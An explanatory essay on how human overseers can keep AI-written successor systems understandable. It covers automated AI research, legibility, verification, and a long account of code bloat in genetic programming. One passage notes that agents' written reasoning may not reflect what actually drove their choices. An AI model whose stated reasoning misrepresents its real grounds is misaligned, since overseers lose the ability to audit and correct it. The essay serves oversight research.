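# Keeping AI-written successor systems legible to human overseers

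## What it means for an AI-built system to be legible

A successor system is an AI system that an earlier AI system built, wholly or in part. Large language models, which learn from text to produce prose and code, now do a good deal of this building. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. But the scale has grown, and overseers, the people responsible for approving, correcting or stopping an AI system or the work that builds it, may no longer be able to work out what they are approving.

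Leading developers want to automate more of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. The company reports that it has reached a lesser goal, a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days' length. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour (an agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, using tools). At Anthropic, the company's model Claude led 26% of model research and development in August 2026, with a person supervising, up from none in February, as Huamani reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (2026). Boris Cherny, the creator of its coding agent Claude Code, has written that Anthropic is "pushing toward" a stage at which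 the loop is fully closed and Claude starts most of the agents. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Experts disagree about where this leads. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, brought company researchers, officials, academics and forecasters together in July 2025 to discuss it. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, record broad agreement that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI-driven improvements to AI compound very fast, is possible and warrants preparation now. Participants differed widely on how likely it is. They also talked past each other, because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds:

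- AI takes over an ever larger share of research and each gain speeds up the next, until human understanding of the process drops towards zero.
- AI takes over an ever larger share of research, but the returns run out and capabilities level off fairly early (the "fizzle").
- AI automates coding and experiments but not, for instance, the invention of new research programmes. The slow human steps then set the overall pace, and people stay closely involved.
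- Progress keeps demanding new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so people remain central even if progress is rapid.

New evidence may not settle the disagreement, because each side can explain away results that seem to contradict its view. When models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, one side attributed it to a limit on general intelligence and the other to poor software tools that somebody would soon improve.

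A fizzle, in which capabilities stall after AI has done most of the research, is nearly as much of a problem for legibility as an explosion, because overseers still have to answer for systems whose making few people followed. Toner and colleagues expect heavy automation to produce "fewer human-legible outputs with less time for human review", and they note that researchers in 2025 already found it hard to understand fully what their models produced. Agents did much less then. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked.

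### The parts of a successor system

Whether a person can read a successor system depends on which part of it is in question.

| Part | What it is | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The program that adjusts the network's weights, and the infrastructure that runs it across many machines | All of it, as text |
| Architecture | The layout of the network: the kinds of layer, their number and size, and how they connect | All of it, usually as a short stretch of code and some settings |
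| Data pipeline | The code that gathers, filters or generates training material, and the material itself | The code and any single item, but never the whole collection |
| Scaffold | The ordinary code around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop | All of it, including any instructions in plain language |
| Weights | The numbers the network learns in training, which fix its behaviour | The digits, from which a reader learns almost nothing |

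AI systems now work on every part of a successor system that people can read, including the code and the training data. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January 2026 and has grown since, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. An employee of a frontier company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks on which future models would practise. The training run produces the weights, so no person or model writes them.

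Clean code can do only so much to make a trained model legible. A few hundred lines of Python are enough to train a small language model. The script defines the layers, loads a batch of text, measures how badly the network predicts each next word, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. A student can follow it in an afternoon. With larger settings and enough hardware, much the same script produces a network of seven billion weights. Reading one weight per second, day and night, would take about 220 years, and the reader would still not know how the model answers a question about chemistry. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, make the general point that the behaviour emerges from training, so designers never express it in the program, and nobody can yet read it off the program or the parameters.

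The script is still worth reading, because it is where an overseer would discover that test questions had leaked into the training data or that the model was rewarded for something nobody wanted. But overseers would learn different things from the script than from the weights. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose reflect this difference. Staff would have to explain their own work to an independent examiner and show a thorough understanding of its design and implementation, but they would need to understand the model's inner workings only as well as the industry at large does, and the industry understands little about them.

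### Legibility as a relation

Legibility is how readily a competent person with limited time can work out what an artifact does and why, well enough to predict its behavior and find its faults. It can depend on who the reader is, how much time they have and what they want to know. Suppose a scaffold is two thousand lines long. An engineer can probably find out in ten minutes whether it ever lets the model delete a file, by searching for the handful of commands that delete things. It might take a week of reading and experiment to find out whether the agent will stop sensibly when its task makes no sense. A lawyer on the company's board couldn't answer either question in the time a board member has.

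Work on tools for supervising coding agents supports this definition of legibility. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) cites Passi's argument that showing people everything an agent does is infeasible, and that useful visibility depends on the user, the task and the context. It also cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose participants found generated code difficult to review and often relied on test results instead. A passing test is evidence about how code behaves, but it may not show how a change fits into the surrounding code, which the next person to alter that code will want to know.

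Because the definition of legibility includes the reader, legibility can fall while the code stays unchanged. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, without making them significantly faster on average. A reader with an AI assistant may be much quicker, but relies on the assistant's explanation being true. The proposed audits forbid AI help during the examination, so they measure what people understand on their own.

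### Correctness, interpretability and verification

Code can be legible and still be wrong. Suppose a training script averages the error over each batch by dividing by 32, although the last batch holds only 20 examples. A competent reader sees the mistake within a minute because the code is clear. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly divides "good code" into code that works and code that another engineer can understand and build on. The company considers the evidence on whether Claude's code works to be clear, but it relies on staff opinion to judge whether engineers can understand and build on it. Staff disagree, though many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly level with it by mid-2026.

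Code can work correctly and still be hard to follow, and optimising for speed can encourage this. With each new model, Anthropic runs a test in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The faster code may or may not be hard to follow, but the score does not reward readability.

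Interpretability here means how far people can explain a network's behaviour from its trained weights. The training script above is legible code that produces an uninterpretable network. The reverse can also happen. A model that predicts an apartment's rent from its floor area and its distance to the nearest station has three weights, and anyone can see what each one does. But the program that cleaned the rental listings for it may be ten thousand lines that no one dares to change.

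Formal verification is machine-checked proof that a program or argument meets a precise statement. The most striking example of it without legibility is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on November 20, 2026. He made it with Claude, and it has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the file was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, some by third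 parties and in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct, but mathematicians cannot yet read it. Torres notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that the checks establish the theorem without explaining it, and Alpöge published no paper that explains it. A written version runs to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), though Alpöge bets that most of the material is unnecessary. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so this one does not qualify as a proof.

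A more practical difficulty for overseers of AI systems is that no one has a short, agreed definition of acceptable behaviour for a successor system. The mathematicians needed to read only the theorem's statement, which takes a few lines in Mathlib and which everyone had agreed on beforehand. An engineer might prove that one routine in a successor system never writes outside its own folder, which would be valuable, but people would still need other ways to understand everything that proof doesn't cover.

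### Five possible sources of opacity

Several quite different things could make an AI-built system hard to understand, and they call for different remedies. Five are plausible enough to test against actual cases:

1. Code with no effect. A reader cannot tell in advance which lines matter, and so spends time on lines that do nothing.
2. Dependence on unstated conditions. A program may work only on a particular chip, or with one version of a library, and no amount of staring at its text will bring that out.
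3. Unexplained constants and learned parts. If a search process settles on 0.0137 because that value scored best, a reader can see the number and test other values, but there may be no derivation to find.
4. Sheer volume. Each page may be clear and the whole still beyond anyone's reach. At one line per second, the Riemann proof would take about 590 eight-hour days to read through once.
5. Lost reasons for design choices. The code survives, while whatever led to this design over another does not.

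Bodkin and colleagues think the first problem will be the volume of AI work, which threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts could not understand given time. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more. This is testimony from a few insiders, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to one human workday.

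The case of lost reasons is less clear. In an analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. The person who approved the result may therefore never have known the reason for a given detail. On the other hand, agents leave extensive logs and written reasoning, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that these could make their work more transparent and auditable than equivalent human work. That seems right, since human programmers often record no reasons at all. But the records help only if someone can find the relevant passage among the logs of thousands of agents, and if the written reasoning reflects what actually drove the choice.

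Three kinds of safeguard address these problems. Simplicity pressures penalise size or complexity during search or training, in the hope that the resulting system is short enough to read. Module boundaries divide a system into parts that a person can understand and change through a small, stated interface, without holding the rest in mind. Review tools help people focus their limited reading time on the parts most likely to contain problems. Examples include automated reviewers that look for bugs and the graphical view in *Vibe-GUIDE*, which shows how an agent's actions alter a project's structure.

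## Why programs evolved by genetic programming fill with code that does nothing

Much of what researchers know about code with no effect comes from genetic programming, which searches for programs by repeatedly selecting, recombining and randomly changing them. The method is older than large language models and does not need one. Most of the experiments use toy problems, so researchers can run the search for a million generations and test every part of the winning program to find out how much of it has any effect.

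### How genetic programming works

In the usual version, each program is a tree. The leaves hold inputs and constants, each node above them applies an operation to the values from below, and the node at the top, the root, gives the program's output. The search then goes like this:

1. The system generates a population of small random trees, typically hundreds or thousands of them.
2. It runs every program on a set of test cases and compares the outputs with the right answers. The resulting score is the program's fitness.
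3. It selects parents, with a bias towards high fitness. In a tournament, for instance, it draws seven programs at random and takes the best.
4. It makes children. In subtree crossover it picks a random node in each of two parents, cuts out the first parent's branch at that point and puts a copy of the second parent's branch in its place. In mutation it alters a single node, or swaps a branch for a new random one.
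5. The children replace the old population, and the cycle repeats from step 2 until some program is good enough or time runs out.

Genetic programming does not require anyone to specify the form of the solution in advance. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) counts a satellite antenna and new quantum algorithms among the method's successes. In both fields, people could test automatically whether a design was good but did not know how to produce one.

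In the early 1990s, researchers began to notice that average program size in a run would stay about the same for some generations and then grow rapidly, usually with no matching rise in fitness. This is called bloat, which Poli and colleagues define as program growth without a significant return in fitness. Some growth is necessary because the first random programs are often too small to solve anything.

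Suppose the task is to find a program that returns x². An evolved solution might look like this:

```
+
├── ×
│   ├── x
│   └── x
└── ×
    ├── −
    │   ├── x
    │   └── x
    └── +
        ├── 3
        └── ×
            ├── 7
            └── x
```

The upper branch computes x × x. The lower branch multiplies x − x, which is always zero, by 3 + 7x, and so adds nothing. The five nodes of 3 + 7x are an intron, a part of an evolved program that has no effect on its output. Any other calculation could replace them and the program would still return x². But if a mutation changed one x in x − x to a 2, the lower branch would no longer always equal zero, and most of the program's answers would be wrong.

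A zero is easy to spot in a program tree of 13 nodes, but in a tree of 15,000 it may be the result of a calculation hundreds of nodes long, and nothing in the text marks it. Bloated programs also take longer to run and may do worse on new data. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, a 2026 paper, links this worse performance to the larger set of programs that a bloated search considers, which may make it easier to fit chance patterns in the training data.

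### Selection makes programs grow

Crossover looks like the obvious culprit, because it pastes code into programs. But it also cuts code out, and on average it removes as much as it inserts. Poli and McPhee expressed the consequence in a size evolution equation, which the *Field Guide* gives in this form:

E[μ(t+1)] = Σ ℓ × p(ℓ, t)

Here μ(t+1) is the mean program size in the next generation, E is the expected value, ℓ is a program size, and p(ℓ, t) is the probability that selection picks a program of that size from the current generation. The sum runs over all sizes. The equation has no term for crossover, and it holds for any subtree crossover that treats the two parents symmetrically.

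Under fitness-proportional selection, a program's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the population's total fitness. In this example, the population has four programs with a total fitness of 26.

| Size | Fitness | Share of population | Probability of selection | Size × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 4/26 = 0.154 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.25 | 6/26 = 0.231 | 4.62 |
| 30 | 7 | 0.25 | 7/26 = 0.269 | 8.08 |
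| 40 | 9 | 0.25 | 9/26 = 0.346 | 13.85 |

The mean size is now 25, and the expected mean in the next generation is about 28.1. If all four programs had scored the same, each would have had a 0.25 probability of being selected, and the expected mean would have stayed at 25 no matter how much code was moved by crossover.

In this example the longer programs are better, so the extra size has brought a benefit. Bloat is harder to explain, because selection keeps favouring longer programs after scores have stopped improving. The equation does not explain why, but any explanation has to be consistent with it.

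### Four explanations of bloat

The best-known explanation is that useless code protects useful code. Researchers usually credit it to Andrew Singleton, who wrote an early genetic programming system. In the tree above, crossover that picks a node at random lands in the intron 5 times in 13, or 38% of the time, and the child then scores exactly the same as its parent. If the intron grew to 500 nodes, the chance would be 500 in 508, or 98%. Langdon explains in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* that this matters late in a run, when almost no child improves on its parents. The children that survive are then the ones that crossover has not broken, and long programs have more of those.

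Even a very small selective advantage for larger programs is enough to make programs grow. If 500 programs have a mean size of 10,000 nodes, and all have a perfect score except one broken child of 4,000 nodes, selection almost never picks the broken one, so the expected mean rises to 10,012. That is a gain of 0.12%, but a similar gain in every generation would more than triple the mean size within a thousand generations.

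The protection theory remains prominent, according to *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025), but there is evidence against its simplest form. In *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns*, Luke (2000) prevented one kind of intron, inviable code, from spreading through the population. The trees should have grown less if introns caused growth, but they grew more. Luke concluded that introns, including inviable code, accumulate because trees grow.

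Soule and Foster proposed another mechanism, removal bias. Inactive code tends to sit low in a tree, in branches that are smaller than average. A crossover that cuts out only inactive code therefore removes a small branch, but the branch that replaces it can be any size. In the x² program, a harmless crossover inside the intron removes at most five nodes and might insert fifty. As a result, children that keep their parents' fitness are larger on average than their parents.

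*Fitness Causes Bloat* (Langdon and Poli, 1997) gives a more general argument, which does not depend on crossover. Langdon and Poli evolved programs that steer an artificial ant along a trail, with and without selection for fitness, and found that selection caused the programs to grow. They argue that once a search can no longer find better programs, it mostly accepts equally good ones, and there are far more long programs with a given score than short ones. A binary tree with five operations can take 42 shapes, and one with ten can take 16,796, without counting the different contents its nodes could have. Above a certain length, the share of programs that compute any particular function stays roughly constant, so the number that compute it rises with the total. The argument should apply to any search that judges programs of varying length by a fixed score, which makes it the most relevant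 of the four to newer kinds of program search.

In 2002 Terence Soule and Robert Heckendorn tested these three explanations against one another. They added mutations that altered single nodes, which can damage a program but cannot change its size. Programs grew more, as expected if size protects against damage. They also compared the size of the branch that each crossover removed with the change in fitness. Children tended to do worse when the removed branch was bigger, while the size of the inserted branch mattered much less, which supports removal bias. Soule and Heckendorn thought their results counted against the idea that programs simply drift towards the sizes at which solutions are most common.

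Their finding about protection is compatible with Luke's. Damage can favour large programs even if inviable code does not protect them, because a tree can make changes harmless in other ways.

Crossover bias, the most recent of the four explanations, comes from Dignum and Poli. Crossover doesn't change the mean program size, but it spreads the sizes out. Suppose crossover takes two copies of the 13-node tree and swaps the whole of one with a single leaf of the other. One child has 1 node and the other has 25, so the mean is still 13. Repeated crossover produces many tiny programs, and a program of one or two nodes can solve almost nothing. Selection discards them, which raises the mean, and crossover makes more of them in the next generation. This explanation follows from the size equation, and it probably matters most while programs are still fairly small.

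These explanations can all be partly right, since each gives a reason for selection to favour longer programs. In 2008 Poli and colleagues wrote that the field still had no single accepted theory of bloat. A later measurement helps to rank two of these explanations in long runs. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) examined 6,695 children that scored worse than their parents in a typical run. About half were smaller than the parent that supplied their root, and 30% were larger, so damaging crossovers tended to remove code. But 90% of those parents were already smaller than average, and that gap was much larger than the change in size from crossover. In that run, at least, smaller programs were at a disadvantage mainly because they were easier to break.

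### Runs of up to a million generations

William Langdon, a computer scientist now at University College London, has studied for more than 25 years what happens when nothing limits program size. In *Quadratic Bloat*, he predicted the growth rate from two observations. Program trees get deeper by a roughly constant number of levels per generation, and evolved trees come to have the shape of random trees, whose depth is about √(2π × size). A random tree 1,000 levels deep therefore has about 160,000 nodes, and one 2,000 levels deep has about 640,000. If depth grows at a constant rate, size should eventually grow as the square of the number of generations.

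Runs of up to 600 generations partly confirmed this. The exponent rose to about 1.9 when the task was to match a polynomial, but it reached only 1.5 on the 6-multiplexer, a logic problem in which two address bits determine which of four data bits the program must return. Langdon attributed the difference to programs growing so large that crossover no longer damaged them. In some generations every program had the same score, so selection could not favor any of them.

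The 2017 runs took the multiplexer much further. At generation 400, a typical perfect program had 15,495 nodes, of which 111 affected the output. By generation 4,000, the perfect programs ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, yet all the effective code in the population fitted into 721 nodes around the root. A person can write a 6-multiplexer in 27 nodes with the same four logical operations, so even the effective part was several times longer than necessary.

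Introns in the strict sense provided only part of this protection. Langdon found that the effective code was surrounded by constants, which are branches that return the same value on every test. An AND node with one input that is always 0 returns 0 whatever its other input is, and evolution can build such a 0 in many ways. Huge branches of useless code lay below the constants. In the 500 generations after every program had first reached a perfect score, 99.6% of children differed from their parent only below a constant, and almost all of them still worked.

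Bloat may have a limit, because growth depends on crossover producing at least an occasional child that scores worse. When all the programs score the same, selection is random and the mean size wanders up and down. If each of N programs has a core of c effective nodes in a tree of s nodes, crossover hits about N × c/s cores per generation. That falls to one when s = N × c. With 500 programs and a mean core of 497 nodes, the limit would be around 248,500 nodes. Langdon tested the idea with populations of only 50, for which he expected a limit near 25,000. Over ten runs of 100,000 generations, the median of the mean tree size was 42,507. That is the right order of magnitude, but sizes sometimes went far above the limit, with individual trees growing to between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes before sizes fell again.

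It is less clear whether bloat ends when fitness can vary continuously. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, evolved programs to match a sixth-degree polynomial at 48 points. Some runs lasted a million generations, and the largest programs had almost 400 million nodes. In populations of 4,000, program size grew early in the runs with exponents between 1.1 and 1.9. Of eleven runs with populations of 48, seven ran out of memory and only one settled on small programs. Unlike a multiplexer score, which can take only 65 values, an approximation to a polynomial can nearly always get slightly better. In one run, the last improvement came in generation 752,071, in a tree of 13 million nodes.

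A program's size can have little to do with what it accomplishes. In another run, the best program from generation 19 onwards returned 0.0769947 for every input, but the trees grew to as many as 64 million nodes.

Langdon (2026), in *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, later found similar durability in programs of a different form, lists of instructions that read and write a few storage slots, or registers. The programs evolved for 100,000 generations to predict a chaotic time series and reached 4 million instructions. They were typically robust to crossover and mutation, yet hundreds of improvements still appeared in the later stages of the runs. Almost all of the instructions shuffled information between registers without losing any. Cutting away everything beneath a constant, which reduces a multiplexer tree to a few hundred nodes, would therefore probably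 make these programs much less readable than it makes the trees.

### Errors that never reach the output

Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, tested how robust evolved programs are to errors that occur while they run. Langdon evolved ten trees to produce the first twenty Fibonacci numbers, and five of them got all twenty right. The trees had 487,186 nodes between them. Langdon visited every node on each of the twenty tests, replaced the value it had computed with a random integer, and checked whether the program's answer changed. About 99.7% of the 9,743,720 injected errors had no effect on the output.

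The size of the error made little difference. In a second version of the experiment, Langdon only added 1 to each value, and the results were almost the same. But the share of errors that survived fell exponentially with the number of levels they had to pass through, at a rate between e^(−depth/3) and e^(−depth/5). This means each level stopped between 18% and 28% of the errors that reached it, and 14 to 23 levels reduced them a hundredfold. Nine of the ten trees were at least 160 levels deep.

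Langdon attributes this to loss of information. An addition that returns 8 may have received 3 and 5 or 2 and 6, but the operations above it receive only the 8. An error can therefore disappear at any such operation. In the Fibonacci trees, many errors disappeared at a multiplication by zero. Most of the rest disappeared at a function that looks up the program's answer to an earlier test and returns a default value if the request is invalid. If an error changes one invalid request into another, the function still returns the default.

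Nearly all of the text in such a program is irrelevant to a reader. One tree that solved the Fibonacci problem perfectly had 53,305 nodes. Langdon's percentages imply that only 17 of them could change any of the twenty answers when he disturbed nodes one at a time. At one node per second, a person would need almost 15 hours to read the whole tree and wouldn't know in advance where those 17 were. In practice they would be near the root, and software can find them by repeating Langdon's experiment. Code with no effect is therefore one of the easier sources of opacity to reduce automatically.

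Such a tool can only show that code has no effect on the inputs tested. The multiplexer has 64 possible inputs and Langdon tested them all, so code that had no effect in his tests has no effect on any input. The Fibonacci tests stop at the twentieth number. Suppose a branch is multiplied by a value that is zero for the first twenty numbers but not for the twenty-first. The branch then affects the answer, although selection never favored versions of it that compute something sensible. Someone who deleted it as dead code would change the program without noticing. Disturbing nodes one at a time can also miss pairs of nodes that back each other up.

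The same robustness also hides faults from testers. At the rates Langdon measured, a check five levels above an error would detect between 19% and 37% of disturbances, and a check twenty levels above would detect at most 2%. A program can therefore pass every test with a serious fault deep inside it, and the fault may appear only when a customer supplies an input that lets its effect reach the output. Langdon suggests measuring closer to where changes happen, or evolving programs with a more open structure in which most of the code lies near an output. Adding more tests at the root would help only if the new inputs happened to let the fault's effect reach the root.

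He also argues that ordinary software behaves similarly, since it too loses information as it runs. The principle seems sound, but the 99.7% figure should not carry over. His trees have no side effects and a single output, while a typical program also writes files, logs messages and crashes, which gives people more ways to notice a fault.

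## Simplicity pressures, and whether shorter code is easier to understand

Genetic programming researchers limit bloat either by keeping programs small during the search or by cutting useless code from the best program afterwards. Both approaches can shrink programs a great deal. Researchers have tested much less often whether people find the smaller programs easier to understand. The results so far suggest that, once the obviously useless code is gone, a program's size is a poor guide to how easy it is to understand.

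### Limits on size and depth

The simplest control is a hard limit on the number of nodes or levels in a tree. After each crossover or mutation, the system measures the child and adds it to the next generation if it is within the limit. If the child is too big, many systems use a copy of one of its parents instead.

Poli and colleagues describe an awkward side effect of this. If the limit is 100 nodes, a parent with 97 nodes will often produce children that are too big, and each time the system passes on an exact copy of the parent instead. A parent with 30 nodes rarely gets this benefit, so nearly all of its children differ from it, and many are worse. The population therefore becomes concentrated near the limit. Depth limits produce bushy trees in which most branches reach the maximum depth, while size limits produce stringy trees just under the maximum size. Depth limits also still allow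 very large trees, since a binary tree with 17 levels can have 131,071 nodes.

Systems can avoid the crowding by giving an oversized child a fitness of zero, or by discarding it and trying again, but someone still has to choose the size limit. Poli and colleagues suggest estimating the size of the smallest possible solution and adding 50% to 200%. For the 6-multiplexer, which a person can write in 27 nodes, that gives a limit between 41 and 81 nodes. Nobody can make this estimate with much confidence for a problem nobody has solved, and a limit that is too low rules out every program that works.

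Some systems instead change how they make children. Size-fair crossover measures the branch it cuts from one parent and avoids choosing a much bigger branch from the other. Hoist mutation replaces a branch with a piece of that branch, so the child is always smaller than its parent.

### Penalties on size

Parsimony pressure is a penalty on program size that the system applies during the search. In the usual version, selection uses this score:

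f(x) − c × size(x)

Here f(x) is the original fitness of program x, size(x) is its number of nodes, and c is a constant called the parsimony coefficient. If c is 0.1, a branch of 50 nodes carries a penalty of 5 points, so it improves a program's chances of being selected only if it raises the original fitness by more than 5. The system still uses the original fitness to detect a solution and stop the run.

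Minimum description length sets the trade-off between a program's size and its accuracy by measuring both in bits. It adds the bits needed to write down the program to the bits needed to list its errors, and selects the program with the smallest total. Suppose a program sorts 1,024 emails into spam and legitimate mail. Ten bits are enough to identify any one email, so each error adds 10 bits to the total. A branch that takes 60 bits to write down is worth keeping if it corrects seven errors, but not if it corrects five. This method replaces the choice of c with the choice of an encoding, because a different encoding might fit the same branch into 40 bits.

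The Tarpeian method, named after the cliff from which ancient Romans threw criminals, picks some of the longer-than-average programs at random and sets their fitness to zero. These programs cannot become parents, and the system saves time by not running them. The four programs from the previous section had sizes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fitnesses of 4, 6, 7 and 9. Without size control, their expected mean size rose from 25 to 28.1 in one generation. If each of the two longer programs had a 35% chance of elimination, the expected mean would stay at 25, but the best of the four would also be lost 35% of the time.

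Operator equalisation, which Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli proposed in 2008, controls the whole distribution of program sizes. The system sorts programs into bins by size, such as 1 to 10 nodes and 11 to 20, sets a target number for each bin, and rejects children whose bin is already full. Sara Silva and Dignum later made the targets follow fitness, so a bin whose programs score twice as well on average gets twice as many places. Large programs can then multiply only if they are doing better. In tests, this came close to eliminating bloat, though a system can waste a lot of work on children that it rejects.

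In 2006 Sean Luke and Liviu Panait compared nine methods of bloat control, each combined with a depth limit, on four test problems. They found that a depth limit combined with a penalty for size was generally more effective than either alone. The best method varied by problem, although some settings worked fairly well on all four.

### How large the penalty should be

If c is too small, programs still bloat. If it is too large, the search selects mostly for size, not for what the programs do, and converges on tiny, useless ones. Poli and colleagues note that good values depend on the problem, the available operations and the other settings, so a value that worked in one run may fail in another.

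Poli and Nicholas McPhee found a way to calculate c from the population itself. Under fitness-proportional selection, subtracting the current mean size from both sides of the size evolution equation in the previous section gives:

expected change in mean size = Cov(size, fitness) / mean fitness

Cov is the covariance of size and fitness, which is the average across programs of (size minus mean size) times (fitness minus mean fitness). It is positive when longer programs tend to score better. In the four-program example, the covariance is 20 and the mean fitness is 6.5, so the expected change is 20/6.5, or about 3.1 nodes, which matches the rise from 25 to 28.1.

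Now suppose that selection uses the penalised score instead. The covariance between size and fitness − c × size is:

Cov(size, fitness) − c × Var(size)

Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean size. The expected change in mean size is zero when this expression is zero, which happens when:

c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size)

This is covariant parsimony pressure. The variance of the four sizes is 125, so c = 20/125 = 0.16.

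| Size | Fitness | Penalty | Adjusted fitness | Probability of selection | Size × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.28 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 7 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 0.22 | 6.6 |
| 40 | 9 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 0.26 | 10.4 |

The last column adds up to 25, so the expected mean size does not change. The value 0.16 is the slope of the best-fit line of fitness against size for the four programs. Selection therefore favours programs that do better than their size predicts. The drawback is that the 20-node program now has the best chance of becoming a parent, even though the 40-node program scores 50% higher.

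Other values of c cause problems with the same four programs. If c is 0.05, the expected mean size rises to 27.6, almost as much as with no penalty. If c is 0.22, the adjusted scores are 1.8, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Selection then picks the worst program 45% of the time and the best one only 5% of the time, and the expected mean size falls to 17.5 in a single generation.

Because the covariance and variance change as programs evolve, the system has to recalculate c in every generation. It can also steer the mean size. To change it by d nodes, the same algebra gives:

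c = (Cov(size, fitness) − d × mean fitness) / (Var(size) − d × mean size)

In the example, shrinking the mean size by one node requires a c of about 0.177. Poli and colleagues show runs of 500 generations on the 6-multiplexer in which the mean size stays at 150 nodes, grows by one node per generation, or rises and falls in a wave between 100 and 200 nodes.

This gives precise control, but only over the average size. A 150-node multiplexer program is more than five times as long as necessary, and much of it may still be introns. The penalty is c per node whether the code is useless or part of a helpful but wordy calculation.

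### Removing useless code after the search

Useless code that survives the search is still a burden on whoever has to interpret and maintain the program, as Spector and Helmuth (2014), in *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber*, point out. Some of it is easy to remove. Markus Brameier and Wolfgang Banzhaf devised a method for linear genetic programming, whose programs are lists of instructions. Take this program, in which the register r0 holds the input at the start and the output at the end:

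```
1   r1 = r0 * 2
2   r2 = r1 + 3
3   r1 = r0 - 1
4   r0 = r1 * r1
```

The method works backwards from the last line and keeps a list of the registers whose values matter. The list starts with only the output, r0.

- Line 4 writes to r0, so it stays. It needs the value of r1, so r1 replaces r0 on the list.
- Line 3 writes to r1, so it stays too. It needs r0, which replaces r1 on the list.
- Line 2 writes to r2, which is not on the list, so it goes.
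- Line 1 writes to r1, which is no longer on the list because line 3 overwrites it. Line 1 goes as well.

Two lines remain, and they compute (r0 − 1)². The method processes each line only once, so it is fast enough to use on every program before testing. The system removes the introns from a copy and runs the copy, while the original keeps its introns and stays in the breeding population. This saves running time without affecting evolution.

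The backward pass finds code whose result never reaches the output. It doesn't find code whose result reaches the output and makes no difference there. Suppose a program contains these two lines:

```
r1 = r0 - r0
r0 = r0 + r1
```

The pass keeps both, because the output depends on r1, even though r1 is always zero. Recognising this intron requires the rule x − x = 0. A simplifier can have that rule and hundreds more, such as x × 1 = x, but no tool can find every such intron in every program. In a language with loops, a line may matter only if an earlier loop ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for all programs whether they end. Without loops, a tool could in principle try every input, but a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, compared with 64 for the multiplexer.

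A tool can also remove code by trial and error. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues tested this in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (2017), using programs in Push, a language for genetic programming in which any sequence of instructions is a valid program. Their tool deletes one or a few random pieces of a program and runs the rest on the training cases, the examples that the search used to calculate fitness. The tool keeps the deletion if the program makes exactly the same errors as before, and otherwise restores the code. It repeats this 10,000 times, which takes as many program evaluations as ten generations of a search with 1,000 programs.

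Helmuth and colleagues started with almost 900 evolved programs, which solved all the training cases for 24 exercises from introductory programming courses. They wrote five versions of the tool and ran each one 100 times on every program. For most exercises, the average program shrank to half its original size or less, and the choice of version made little difference.

The shorter programs were also more likely to work on new inputs. Before simplification, 65% of the programs passed tests that the search had never used, and afterwards 76% did. About a third of the simplifications of failing programs passed, and most of these were programs of size below about 25. Among simplifications of programs that had already passed, only 3,735 out of 293,000 failed.

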